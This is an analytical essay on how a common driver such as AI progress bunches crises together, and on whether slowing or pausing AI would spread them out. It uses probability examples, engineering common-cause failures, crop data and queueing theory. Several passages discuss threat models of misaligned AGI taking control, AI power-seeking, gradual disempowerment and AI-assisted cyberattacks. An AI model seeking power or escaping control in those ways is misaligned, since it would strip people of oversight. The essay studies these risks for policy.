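A mixed version of the theatre example illustrates what this means for policy. Suppose the actors share bad food as before, but whenever the leading lady is ill, she has a 30% chance of infecting the leading man if he would otherwise have been well. Both are ill on 10.2% of nights. Separate dressing rooms, if they stop the infection completely, reduce this to 7.3%. Better restaurants reduce it to 3.7%, and both measures together reduce it to 1%. Acting on the common cause achieves more here, but only because of the numbers chosen. With rarer bad food and an easily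 transmitted infection, separate dressing rooms would achieve more.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not give such figures for the links in 2008, so we cannot tell from their account whether tighter credit would have prevented more harm than stronger barriers between banks. The same uncertainty affects the case for slowing AI. If some AI-driven challenges mainly set off others, protecting against those initial challenges could achieve part of what a slowdown is meant to do.

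## How a common cause changes the odds of many crises at once

A common cause can make years with many crises and years with none far more frequent without changing the average number of crises per year.

### Ten challenges and one driver

Suppose a society faces ten challenges, and each has a 10% chance of becoming a crisis in any given year. That makes one crisis a year on average. If the challenges are independent, five or more become crises in the same year about once every 600 years (0.16% of years).

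Now suppose all ten depend on one driver, which runs fast in one year out of five and slowly in the other four. Each challenge has a 42% chance of becoming a crisis in a fast year and a 2% chance in a slow one. A fast year brings 4.2 crises on average and a slow year 0.2, so the long-run average is still one a year (0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1). But five or more crises now occur in about 8.4% of years, or about once every twelve years.

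| Crises in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent challenges | 35% | 39% | 19% | 6% | 1% | 0.16% |
| Common driver | 65% | 14% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 8.4% |

Crisis-free years rise from 35% to 65%, while ordinary years with one or two crises become much rarer.

The driver makes more difference to large clusters than to small ones. Any two of the challenges both become crises in 3.6% of years, compared with 1% if they were independent. That is less than a fourfold increase, compared with about fiftyfold for clusters of five or more. Someone who compared the challenges two at a time would find a correlation of only 0.28 and might underestimate how often half of them become crises together.

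A short record can also mislead. A decade has an 11% chance of containing no fast year, and an observer who relied on such a decade would probably estimate about 0.2 crises a year, a fifth of the true figure.

### What keeping the driver slow would achieve

Keeping the driver slow every year would cut the average from 1 crisis a year to 0.2, and the yearly chance of five or more would drop below one in a million. Eliminating one of the ten crises would cut the average only to 0.9, whether the crises were independent or shared a driver. With a common driver, five or more of the remaining nine would still strike in about 6% of years.

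Slowing the driver is worthwhile in this example because the risk from each challenge in slow years is assumed to be only 2%. If each challenge had an 8% chance in slow years and 18% in fast ones, the average number of crises would again be 1, but keeping the driver slow would cut it only to 0.8. With 9% and 14%, keeping the driver slow would help no more than abolishing a single challenge. The example is therefore not evidence that slowing AI would help. That depends on how much lower each risk would be at a slower pace, and on whether a slowdown would prevent a crisis or only change when it arrives.

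### Backups that fail together

Engineers have a long-established way to calculate the effect of a common cause. They fit important machinery with backups, which are worth much less if one event can disable them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which may still be the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part due to common causes:

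λ = λ(independent) + λ(common)

β = λ(common) / λ

Beta is therefore the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause.

Take two backups that each fail on 1% of the occasions when someone needs them. If the failures are independent, both backups fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that β is 0.1, so a tenth of each backup's failures are common to both. Each then fails independently on 0.9% of demands, and both fail from the common cause on another 0.1%. The chance of losing both is

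0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108

or about eleven times as high as before. The common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures.

With β at 0.1, adding a third backup reduces the risk of total failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%, and no number of further backups can bring it below 0.1%. If failures were independent, the third backup would reduce the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million.

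The result depends heavily on beta, which engineers often have to estimate by judgement. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary and that nobody has explained them. Even a beta of 1% would roughly double the chance that both backups in the example fail together.

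The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component it could affect, which may be too pessimistic for large groups. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. These allow for events that disable only some components. The ten-challenge example is similar, since even in a fast year most challenges do not become crises.

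The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011 shows how a common cause can disable a power supply and its backups. The earthquake broke insulators and other equipment and cut off many of the external power supplies to the region's nuclear stations, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The tsunami then flooded Fukushima Daiichi's emergency diesel generators, which were meant for such a loss of power, according to an engineer in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. The water also reached some of the batteries that should have taken over from the generators, and the cores of three reactors melted.

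The earthquake cut outside power, which made the generators necessary, and also caused the tsunami that disabled them. Multiplying the chance of losing outside power by the chance of each generator breaking down would have given a reassuringly small number, but that calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, a shared property that exposes several components to the root cause. At Fukushima, the root cause was the tsunami, and the coupling factor was that the generators and batteries were all within reach of the water. An operator can't prevent a tsunami, but it can put its generators in different places or buy different types. Similarly, with crises in a society, it may be easier to separate the things at risk than to act on the cause.

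### Harvests that fail in the same year

Farming offers unusually good evidence on failures that happen together, because governments have recorded crop yields for decades. Gaupp, Pflug and colleagues studied wheat yields from 1967 to 2012 in *Dependency of Crop Production between Global Breadbaskets*, covering the main growing regions, or "breadbaskets", of the United States, Argentina, India, China and Australia. They removed the long-term trends and then used copulas, which are functions that describe how closely several quantities move together, separately from how much each one varies.

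In the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Haryana, yields in each state fall more than one standard deviation below the trend about one year in six. This happens in both states in the same year 7.5% of the time. If the two states' yields were independent, it would happen 2.4% of the time.

The effect on the country's total harvest is smaller. Once every 20 years, production in India's eight main wheat states should fall to 78.5 million tonnes or less. The figure would be 80.5 million tonnes if the states' harvests were independent, and 76.1 million if they always rose and fell together. The first two figures differ by about 2% of the 2012 harvest, which matters for insurance and grain reserves but is not on the scale of a famine.

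Gaupp and colleagues found that losses were mostly independent between the five countries. If every breadbasket had its own one-in-100-year loss in the same year, the total shortfall would be 26.6 million tonnes. The one-in-100-year loss for the five combined is only 13.4 million tonnes, because a bad year in one country usually coincides with better years elsewhere.

A later study, *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, 2019), estimated how often every breadbasket for a crop would face threatening weather in the same year. Threatening weather meant conditions associated with the worst quarter of yields.

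| Yearly chance that all breadbaskets are at risk | 1967–1990 | 1991–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Maize | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Soybean | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Rice | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The figures for rice are much higher partly because the study included only three rice breadbaskets, compared with seven for wheat.

Conditions had changed within the wheat regions, but the researchers found no significant change in the links between them. The average number of wheat breadbaskets at risk rose by about a sixth, from 3.4 to 4, while the chance that all seven were at risk quadrupled. A common trend can therefore make large clusters much more likely by raising each separate risk a little.

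Links between regions can also help. Very hot growing seasons in the European Union tend to coincide with good rain in Brazil, which can then sell maize to Europe. For wheat, it is unclear whether dependence between regions raises or lowers risk overall. Gaupp and colleagues' main paper includes wheat among the crops for which dependence reduces the expected loss, but in the supplement they found that ignoring dependence would understate simultaneous wheat risks after 1990.

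Threatening weather does not always ruin a harvest. Anderson (2023) counted actual yield shocks in nine breadbaskets. At least three had major wheat failures in 18.4% of years, at least four in 4.6% and at least five in 2.3%. For maize, the figures were 10.3%, 2.3% and 1.1%. The records cover 1931 to 2017, so the lowest percentages represent only one or two years. Climate patterns such as El Niño affected the odds of simultaneous failures. There were fewer of these failures after 1975 than before, even though climate-related shocks had become more frequent. Future risk may still be higher than past records suggest. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* links poor harvests in pairs of regions to large waves in the atmosphere, an effect that climate and crop models tend to underestimate.

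### When correlation lowers the total risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. One such catastrophe is enough, so the total risk is the chance that at least one occurs. Correlation between the risks can lower that chance.

If a 10% risk and a 20% risk are independent, the chance that at least one of the disasters occurs is 28%. Simply adding the risks gives 30%, which double-counts the 2% of cases where both occur. If the less likely disaster could happen only alongside the other, the total risk would be 20%. If the two could never happen together, it would be 30%. Positive correlation thus lowers the total risk by concentrating disasters in fewer possible futures. Negative correlation raises it, which matters for AI if some of its risks are negatively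 correlated.

The ten-challenge example gives the same result. At least one challenge becomes a crisis in 65% of years when the challenges are independent, compared with 35% when they share a common driver. If a single crisis were fatal, the society would be safer with the common driver than with independent challenges.

Correlation also affects how much people gain by removing one risk. If the 10% and 20% risks are independent, eliminating the 10% risk lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 28% to 20%. If the 10% disaster happens only alongside the 20% one, eliminating it leaves that chance at 20%, because the other disaster would still occur.

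Ord treats some dangers as risk factors. A risk factor makes existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. War between great powers is his main example, since it could lead countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats. To measure what removing a risk factor would save, he compares the total risk at two levels of the factor:

P(catastrophe | present level) − P(catastrophe | lowest achievable level)

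Ord suggests that great-power war may add a percentage point or more to existential risk over the next century, which is more than most of the individual risks in his book.

The same measure applies to the ten challenges if we count any crisis as the catastrophe. When the driver runs fast one year in five, the yearly chance of at least one crisis is about 34.5%. If the driver always ran slowly, the chance would be 18.3%, so the driver contributes about 16 percentage points. Eliminating one of the ten challenges would lower the chance by only 1.4 points.

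A crisis that occurs in a fast year depends on both the driver and the challenge, so these savings overlap and cannot be added up to get the total risk. The measure also depends on what is achievable. If nobody could slow the driver, its lowest achievable level would be its present one, and the saving would be zero however much harm the driver did.

### Where response capacity is limited

Most crises are survivable, and people can deal with several if they do not all come at once. Correlation between crises affects the average damage when one crisis uses up the people, money or attention that another needs. If every crisis did the same damage whatever else was happening, the average damage would depend only on the average number of crises.

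Suppose the society with ten challenges can handle only two crises a year. If the challenges are independent, it leaves about one crisis unhandled every twelve years on average. With the common driver, it leaves nearly one unhandled every two years, about five times as many, although the total number of crises has not changed.

To get back to the lower failure rate, the society would need capacity for five crises a year. With capacity for four, it would still do worse than the society with independent challenges and capacity for two. It would also have to pay for this capacity during the 65% of years that bring no crisis, when a finance ministry would be tempted to cut it.

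Correlation does the most harm to a society that copes well in ordinary years but has little capacity to spare. If a society could handle all ten crises at once, or could not handle even one, correlation would make no difference to how many go unhandled.

Countries often make up for limited capacity by helping one another. Trade and grain stores normally compensate for a local crop failure, but Gaupp, Hall and colleagues doubt they would be enough in more extreme conditions, when exporters restrict sales and stocks run low. Insurance has the same weakness. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility pays governments quickly after a hurricane or earthquake, and such a pool costs least when its members seldom claim at the same time. If AI capability brought the same challenges to many governments in the same few years, they would have little spare capacity to help one another.

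## How a common driver sets the spacing of crises

In the ten-challenge example, the driver ran either fast or slowly in a given year, and each challenge could become a crisis at any time. AI capability, by contrast, accumulates, and some challenges arise only once it is high enough. AI-assisted pathogen design, for example, poses no threat until AI systems are good enough at biology. The level of AI capability at which a challenge arises is its capability threshold. If every challenge has such a threshold, the path of AI capability over time determines when each one arises.

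*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes some guesses about the order in which crises might arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI's help before AI systems could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier when willing humans who already hold some power take part. They expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences to come late.

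### Five thresholds

Suppose five challenges have thresholds spaced half a unit apart on a single scale of capability. (Whether AI capability has a single scale is a separate question.) Each challenge is open for 18 months, from the day it arrives until people have dealt with it.

| Pace of the driver | Months in which challenges arrive | Most open at once |
|---|---|---|
| One unit a year | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 3 |
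| Half a unit a year | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 | 2 |
| A quarter of a unit a year | 24, 48, 72, 96, 120 | 1 |
| Accelerating | 6, 12, 15, 16.5, 17.25 | 5 |

If the driver advances one unit a year, three challenges are open at once from month 18 to month 36. At a quarter of that pace, people have six months free between finishing one challenge and facing the next.

In the last row, each gap is half as long as the one before: 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. All five challenges are open together for almost seven months, although the thresholds and the handling time are unchanged.

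Slowing everything by the same factor is an inefficient way to deal with acceleration. Halving the pace would still leave four challenges open at once, and quartering it would leave three. Society would need to cut the pace 24-fold to have only one open at a time, because the last gap would have to grow from 0.75 months to 18.

A speed limit of one unit a year works better than halving the pace. It keeps the first two arrival dates and restores the six-month gaps after them, so no more than three challenges are open at once. The last challenge arrives in month 30, compared with month 34.5 if the pace were halved.

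### Little's law

The number of open challenges is the length of a queue, and a simple formula connects it to the rate of arrivals. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, returns to a theorem he had published in 1961:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average arrival rate and W is the average time an item spends there. If two challenges arrive each year and each lasts 18 months, L is 2 × 1.5 = 3. At half that arrival rate L is 1.5, and at a quarter it is 0.75.

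Little's proof can be illustrated with a supermarket that is empty when it opens and when it closes. Its N customers spend a total time A inside. Dividing A by the opening hours, T, gives the average number of people in the shop. Dividing A by N gives the average length of a visit, and N/T is the arrival rate. The formula is therefore A/T = (N/T) × (A/N). It is exact whether customers arrive evenly or in a rush, and in whatever order the shop serves them, so it remains exact when the driver accelerates.

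However, it gives only an average. Over the first 48 months, the steady path of one unit a year and the accelerating path both create 90 challenge-months of work (5 × 18). Both therefore average just under 1.9 open challenges, but the steady path peaks at three and the accelerating one at five. A slowdown spreads the same total work over more time.

The time W also includes any delay before work on a challenge begins. Suppose a society can deal with only two challenges at once. At one unit a year, the third and fourth challenges each wait six months and the fifth waits a year. On the accelerating path, the waits are 9 months, 13.5 months and just over two years. At half a unit a year, none of them waits. A challenge becomes a crisis when the response comes too late, so the fifth is much more likely to become one on the accelerating path.

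### When AI also speeds up the response

These figures assume that handling time stays at 18 months even if the driver changes. If AI helps people respond, slowing AI may also slow the response.

In the limiting case, people can resolve a challenge only with AI that is 1.5 units more capable than the AI that raised it. If capability grows by one unit a year, that AI takes 18 months to arrive. At half the pace it takes three years, but new challenges also arrive half as often, so the slowdown leaves the number of open challenges unchanged at three.

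A mixed case is more plausible. Suppose nine of the 18 months of handling go on hearings, notice periods and negotiations that AI cannot shorten, while the other nine depend on the pace of AI progress. At half pace, handling takes 27 months (9 + 18). The average number of open challenges then falls from 3 to 2.25, rather than to 1.5 as it would if handling still took 18 months. However much AI progress slows, the average never drops below 1.5.

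How much a slowdown helps therefore depends on which AI people need to respond to a challenge. A slowdown does not make the AI available at a given threshold any less capable. If a government can respond with the same systems that created the challenge, it is as well equipped as before and has more time before the next one. It is worse off only if it has to wait for better AI. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, AI may disrupt public reasoning before it can help anyone govern that disruption.

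Officials sometimes cannot use AI that already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. They propose relaxing the rules that restrict this use, training staff early and collecting the data that specialised tools would need. These measures would shorten the time needed to handle each crisis without changing the driver.

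### Slowdowns and pauses

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified capability level, a definition that fits the threshold model well. Pacing could take the form of a slowdown or a pause, but the two affect the spacing of crises differently.

A slowdown widens every gap for as long as it lasts, while a pause widens only the gap in which it falls and delays every later challenge by the same amount. On the steady path, a 12-month pause just after the second challenge would move the last three from months 18, 24 and 30 to months 30, 36 and 42. Three challenges would still be open at once, but for six months instead of 18. The same pause before the first threshold would not change the spacing, but it would give people another year to prepare.

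Some rules could either widen the gaps between new models or delay every model equally, depending on how companies respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest compulsory safety testing before release. If a company stops work for three months while it awaits each result, every gap grows by three months. If it builds the next model in the meantime, every model comes out three months late and the gaps stay the same.

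The simple account of a pause also assumes that progress resumes at its old pace. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. Its pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × √(computing power used for capability research)

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over this range because better AI does research faster. At full speed, F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and computing power doubles every six months. Gan describes these numbers as judgements rather than estimates.

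Gan's equations give an arrival date for any level of capability, so we can apply them to five challenges. The thresholds in this table are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each challenge again takes 18 months to deal with.

| Month of arrival | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Months with all five open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.7 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Less computing power for research | 18.5 | 24.5 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
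| Only older AI for research | 13.5 | 20.2 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| 12-month pause, then the old path | 21.7 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| 12-month pause, then full effort | 17.5 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 12.3 |

At full speed, each gap is little more than half the one before, much as on the accelerating path.

In the second row, the share of computing power that goes to capability research falls from 50% to 7.7%. This slowdown widens every gap but has the most effect early on, because total computing power keeps growing. The first challenge arrives almost nine months later than at full speed, while the final gap grows only from about 0.7 months to just under one. The policy delays the last challenge by a year but adds only about three months to the time between the first and the last.

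In the third row, the company is allowed to use only the AI it had 21 months earlier for its research. The last challenge again arrives about a year late, but the time between first and last grows from about eight months to nearly 17. The rule weakens the feedback by which AI speeds up its own improvement, so it slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. People also spend longer alongside the most capable systems, which may bring its own risks.

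Both pauses in the table come before the first threshold. After a year, the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original path with 12.5% of that power instead of 50%. Every challenge then arrives exactly 12 months late. If the company instead goes back to using 50%, the last challenge is only about five months late, the gaps between challenges are narrower than if there had been no pause, and all five challenges are open together for longer.

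AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. One of its main questions is whether progress after a pause would resume at the old rate or catch up. Another discussion, *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, argues that a pause followed by very rapid growth might be worse than steady growth, because safety researchers would have less time with the most advanced models and society less time to get used to each new level. The author did not know whether such growth would follow, so they looked for precedents in other technologies.

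The length of a pause could matter too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both a leading developer and a follower comply with. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but just under six after two years of compliance. Stopping the growth of computing power as well as the research would remove one reason the gap shrinks, though people could still have new ideas during the pause.

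Slowing or pausing AI development does not change the order of the thresholds and cannot separate two challenges that share the same threshold. If the same level of skill lets AI replace most programmers and break into most software, job losses and cyberattacks will arrive together however fast AI advances. To separate them, a government would have to act on one of them directly, for example by restricting who can use AI's hacking skills.

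### Moving one challenge at a time

Challenges with a common driver may seem harder to stagger than unrelated ones. A measure aimed at one changes the timing of only that one, and the rest keep arriving as long as the driver persists.

Such a measure can make matters worse. Suppose a government delays the first of the five challenges on the steady path by a year, perhaps by restricting orders for synthetic DNA. That challenge then arrives in month 18, together with the third, and from month 24 four challenges are open instead of three. Delaying the fifth challenge by a year instead would cut the time with three open from 18 months to 12. Postponement relieves the pressure only if it moves a challenge into a quieter period, and there may be no such period if the driver keeps running.

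Some challenges can probably wait until after the rush. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that people can first use superintelligence to consider how to govern space.

But nobody can schedule unrelated shocks either, such as a drought and a bank failure. If challenges arrived at random, still averaging two a year and taking 18 months each, the average number open would again be three. But five or more would be open about 18% of the time, and none about 5% of the time. With a steady driver and evenly spaced thresholds, the number would stay at three. A common driver therefore bunches challenges only if it accelerates or its thresholds lie close together.

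Governments can also use a common driver as a warning by tying their preparations to a level of capability instead of a date. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the automation of half the labour of machine-learning researchers. A trigger point helps only if people know roughly where the thresholds are, and it leaves them less time to prepare the faster the driver accelerates.

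These challenges are harder to stagger with measures taken one at a time, but not as a group if someone can control the driver. Slowing the driver lengthens all the intervals between thresholds, which no single measure can do for independent shocks.

### Starting earlier to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that speeding up AI could spread the crises out. If the intelligence explosion began sooner, it might last longer and have a lower peak speed. If developers improve their algorithms now, fewer improvements will be left when AI takes over the research, so it would have less room to improve its own software before it ran short of computing power.

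Suppose that, with a late start, the five challenges would arrive in months 24, 30, 33, 34.5 and 35.25. With an early start, they might arrive in months 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36. The last challenge comes at about the same time in both cases, but the early start reduces the maximum number open at once from five to three.

An early start leaves less time to prepare, because the first two challenges arrive a year sooner and the third nine months sooner. A government that needs 18 months to pass a law would have it ready for the first challenge with the late start but not with the early one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in part that an early start gives people longer to benefit from excellent AI advice before the later challenges. But that advice cannot replace work that has to begin years ahead, such as negotiating treaties.

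An earlier start could also raise the peak. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. The explosive phase begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. The peak is higher if developers reach that level mainly by spending more rather than by improving software, because most of the software gains are still to come and the large computers they built for training can run more AI researchers.

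In one version of the model, the peak speed more than doubled when the room for extra spending was used up three times as fast before the explosive phase. Some of the parameters are arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more meaningful than its size. One commenter objected that the model underestimates the benefits of spending early, because the world's supply of AI chips is growing and a later rush could use more of them. The model also leaves out the preparation time lost by starting sooner. Even so, the model is a reason to doubt that a general push for faster AI would have the intended effect, since companies in a hurry usually increase their spending as well as improve their software.

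Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* offers some support for a later start. If AI does not fully automate AI research until 2045, Forethought expects progress afterwards to be slower than after an earlier start, and people working on AI safety would have had 20 more years to prepare. The delay itself might not cause the slower progress, though, since both could result from AI research being hard.

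MacAskill and Moorhouse made their proposal in March 2025. If an intelligence explosion has begun since then, it is too late to start it earlier, and any further push to improve algorithms would leave governments less time to prepare.

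## Whether AI capability is one driver or several

The five-threshold example puts every challenge on one scale of AI capability, so a single slowdown delays them all. Real challenges may depend on different skills, on how cheaply people can access AI, or on political decisions that have little to do with how capable the best models are. In that case, a cluster of crises that people blame on AI could have several drivers, and slowing one would delay only some of the crises.

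Two possible drivers, the frontier and diffusion, are easy to confuse. The frontier is the most capable AI anyone has built at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of existing capabilities as models get cheaper, other developers copy them and more people use them.

### Five risks and a footnote

In *Against racing to AGI*, which appeared in July 2025, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Most of their five examples involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work:

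- AGI with goals that conflict with human values takes control.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid AI progress disrupts one part of society after another until a cascade of failures brings the whole down.
- Competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to well-behaved AI systems, until humans no longer control their own institutions.

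Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the list to argue that countries should not race one another to AGI. Alignment alone, which means making AI systems act as their users or designers intend, would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AGI, though supporters of racing often hope that alignment research will keep AGI safe. Suppose that each of the five catastrophes has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others, if AI progress continues at full speed. The chance of at least one is then 41%, and perfect alignment lowers it only to 34%.

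In a footnote, the two philosophers consider the objection that all five hypotheses assume AI capability will rise substantially. They accept this assumption for the sake of argument, because anyone who wants to race to AGI also makes it.

The footnote matters more for the question of a common cause. If all five risks depend on rising capability, they can be independent only for a given rate of progress, as Reichenbach's principle implies. If slow progress cut each risk in the example from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 41% to 5%. With many separate risks, alignment alone achieves less, and changing the driver could achieve more, provided that every risk depends on it.

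### Independent arguments and independent events

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the risks independent in the sense that the hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Predicting a crisis cluster requires knowing whether the crises themselves would occur independently.

A heavy drinker, for example, may die of liver failure or in a car crash. Evidence that his car has good brakes is no reason to worry less about his liver. But drinking raises both risks, and quitting would lower both.

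The argument about AI takeover depends on AI systems having dangerous goals. The argument about preventive war depends only on governments believing that AGI would let a rival dominate them, so someone can reject the first argument and accept the second. But a sudden jump in capability could make both events more likely in the same year. A war could even lead to a takeover if it pushed generals to deploy systems that nobody had tested properly.

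### When safer AI is easier to misuse

The same footnote suggests that some of the risks may be negatively correlated, so that less danger of a takeover means more danger of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains that a would-be dictator needs AGI that reliably carries out his plans, which misaligned AGI would not do. Alignment therefore protects people from the AI but also makes it a better tool for whoever controls it.

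Suppose someone builds AGI, and it is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If it is aligned, there is a 20% chance of catastrophic misuse, and if it is misaligned, there is a 20% chance of a takeover. Each catastrophe then has a 10% chance overall. If better research raises the chance of alignment to 90%, the risk of a takeover falls to 2% but the risk of misuse rises to 18%, so the total risk is still 20%.

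The trade-off need not be this exact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier, but that others could avoid this. They also recommend better governance and "control" methods, which limit the damage an AI system can do even if it has harmful goals.

Some philosophers doubt that misaligned AGI would try to take over. Sharadin (2024) argues that extreme power does not generally serve an AI system's goals better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these downsides would be small for a vastly superior system, and that extra resources would help with any open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure. If Sharadin is right, alignment prevents less harm than its supporters believe but still makes misuse easier.

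Negative correlation weakens the pessimistic reading for this pair of risks, because catastrophes that exclude each other cannot happen together. It weakens the optimistic reading less, because AGI is still a common cause of both. A policy that halved the chance of anyone building AGI would halve both risks, though a policy that only postponed AGI would not.

The two catastrophes may not stay mutually exclusive for long, because if many AI systems are in use, some may obey a dictator while others obey nobody.

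### Capability has more than one dimension

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, warns against relying too much on a "one-dimensional notion" of AI capability. Developers could build systems that are narrow or that act less on their own initiative, and these might provide many of the same benefits with less danger of losing control. Carlsmith discusses Aguirre's (2025) proposal to build "tool AI" instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability. He suspects that this would mean giving up more than its supporters hope, but it would let people steer AI progress as well as slow it.

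The challenges also depend on different properties of AI systems. AI systems would need autonomy and a wide range of skills to seize control, but a narrow model might be enough to help design a pathogen. Employers who want to replace office workers need cheap, reliable AI more than brilliant AI. People may demand rights for an AI system because it seems to have feelings, even if it is bad at mathematics.

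*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from their sources to the harm they could do, and treats a model's capabilities as the source only "where applicable". AI companies' capability tests usually cover three of the six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. The others are a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. A rule that slowed development whenever a model did too well on the usual tests might therefore come too late for these other three risks, or never apply to them.

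In practice, many AI capabilities rise together because the leading companies build general-purpose models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. As long as companies work this way, slowing work on new general-purpose models would slow progress on most capabilities at once. If companies switched to specialised systems for biology, hacking or office work, each could advance at its own pace.

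### Chain reactions among AI risks

Two of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five risks are sequences of smaller crises. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, disruptions such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses build up and interact, weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

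Suppose that AI-generated fakes destroy trust in official statements, and that criminals then use AI to empty thousands of bank accounts. The central bank announces that other accounts are safe, but nobody believes it, and savers rush to withdraw their money. AI is a common stress here, but the bank run also depends on one disruption making another worse. The trigger for the final collapse might have nothing to do with AI.

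Slower AI progress would give these stresses less chance to build up, but it would not restore trust that people had already lost. Better security at the banks might prevent the run even if AI progress did not slow.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is about a slow transfer of control from people to AI systems. It quotes an earlier description by Critch and Russell, in which competition pushes institutions to automate their work and then to deal mainly with other automated institutions, because that is faster. A company that still uses human negotiators becomes an awkward trading partner, so it automates too. Each handover puts pressure on others to follow, so the transfer reinforces itself as well as resulting from rising AI capability.

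*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that both assume uninterrupted AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede much the same premise in their footnote. If progress stopped, AI might never become good enough to run most institutions. But companies and governments have not yet given existing systems all the work those systems can do, so they could continue handing over work for years after progress stopped.

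In Chin's simpler example of a chain reaction, automation causes mass unemployment, which causes political instability. Slowing AI could delay both. Generous support for people who lost their jobs might prevent the instability without delaying the job losses.

### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Four developments in late 2026 show how advances at the frontier, diffusion and other causes can combine. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks is the clearest case of diffusion.

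In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in attacks since September.

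*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's explanation. Attackers were using software originally designed for testing an organisation's defences, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model, while the resellers provide illicit access to models that companies run on their own computers. AI made the attackers' work faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency believed that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

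A frontier slowdown that began in September would have made little difference, because the attackers already had the models they needed. One that began a year or two earlier would probably have delayed the rise, since developers of cheap models tend to follow the frontier. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

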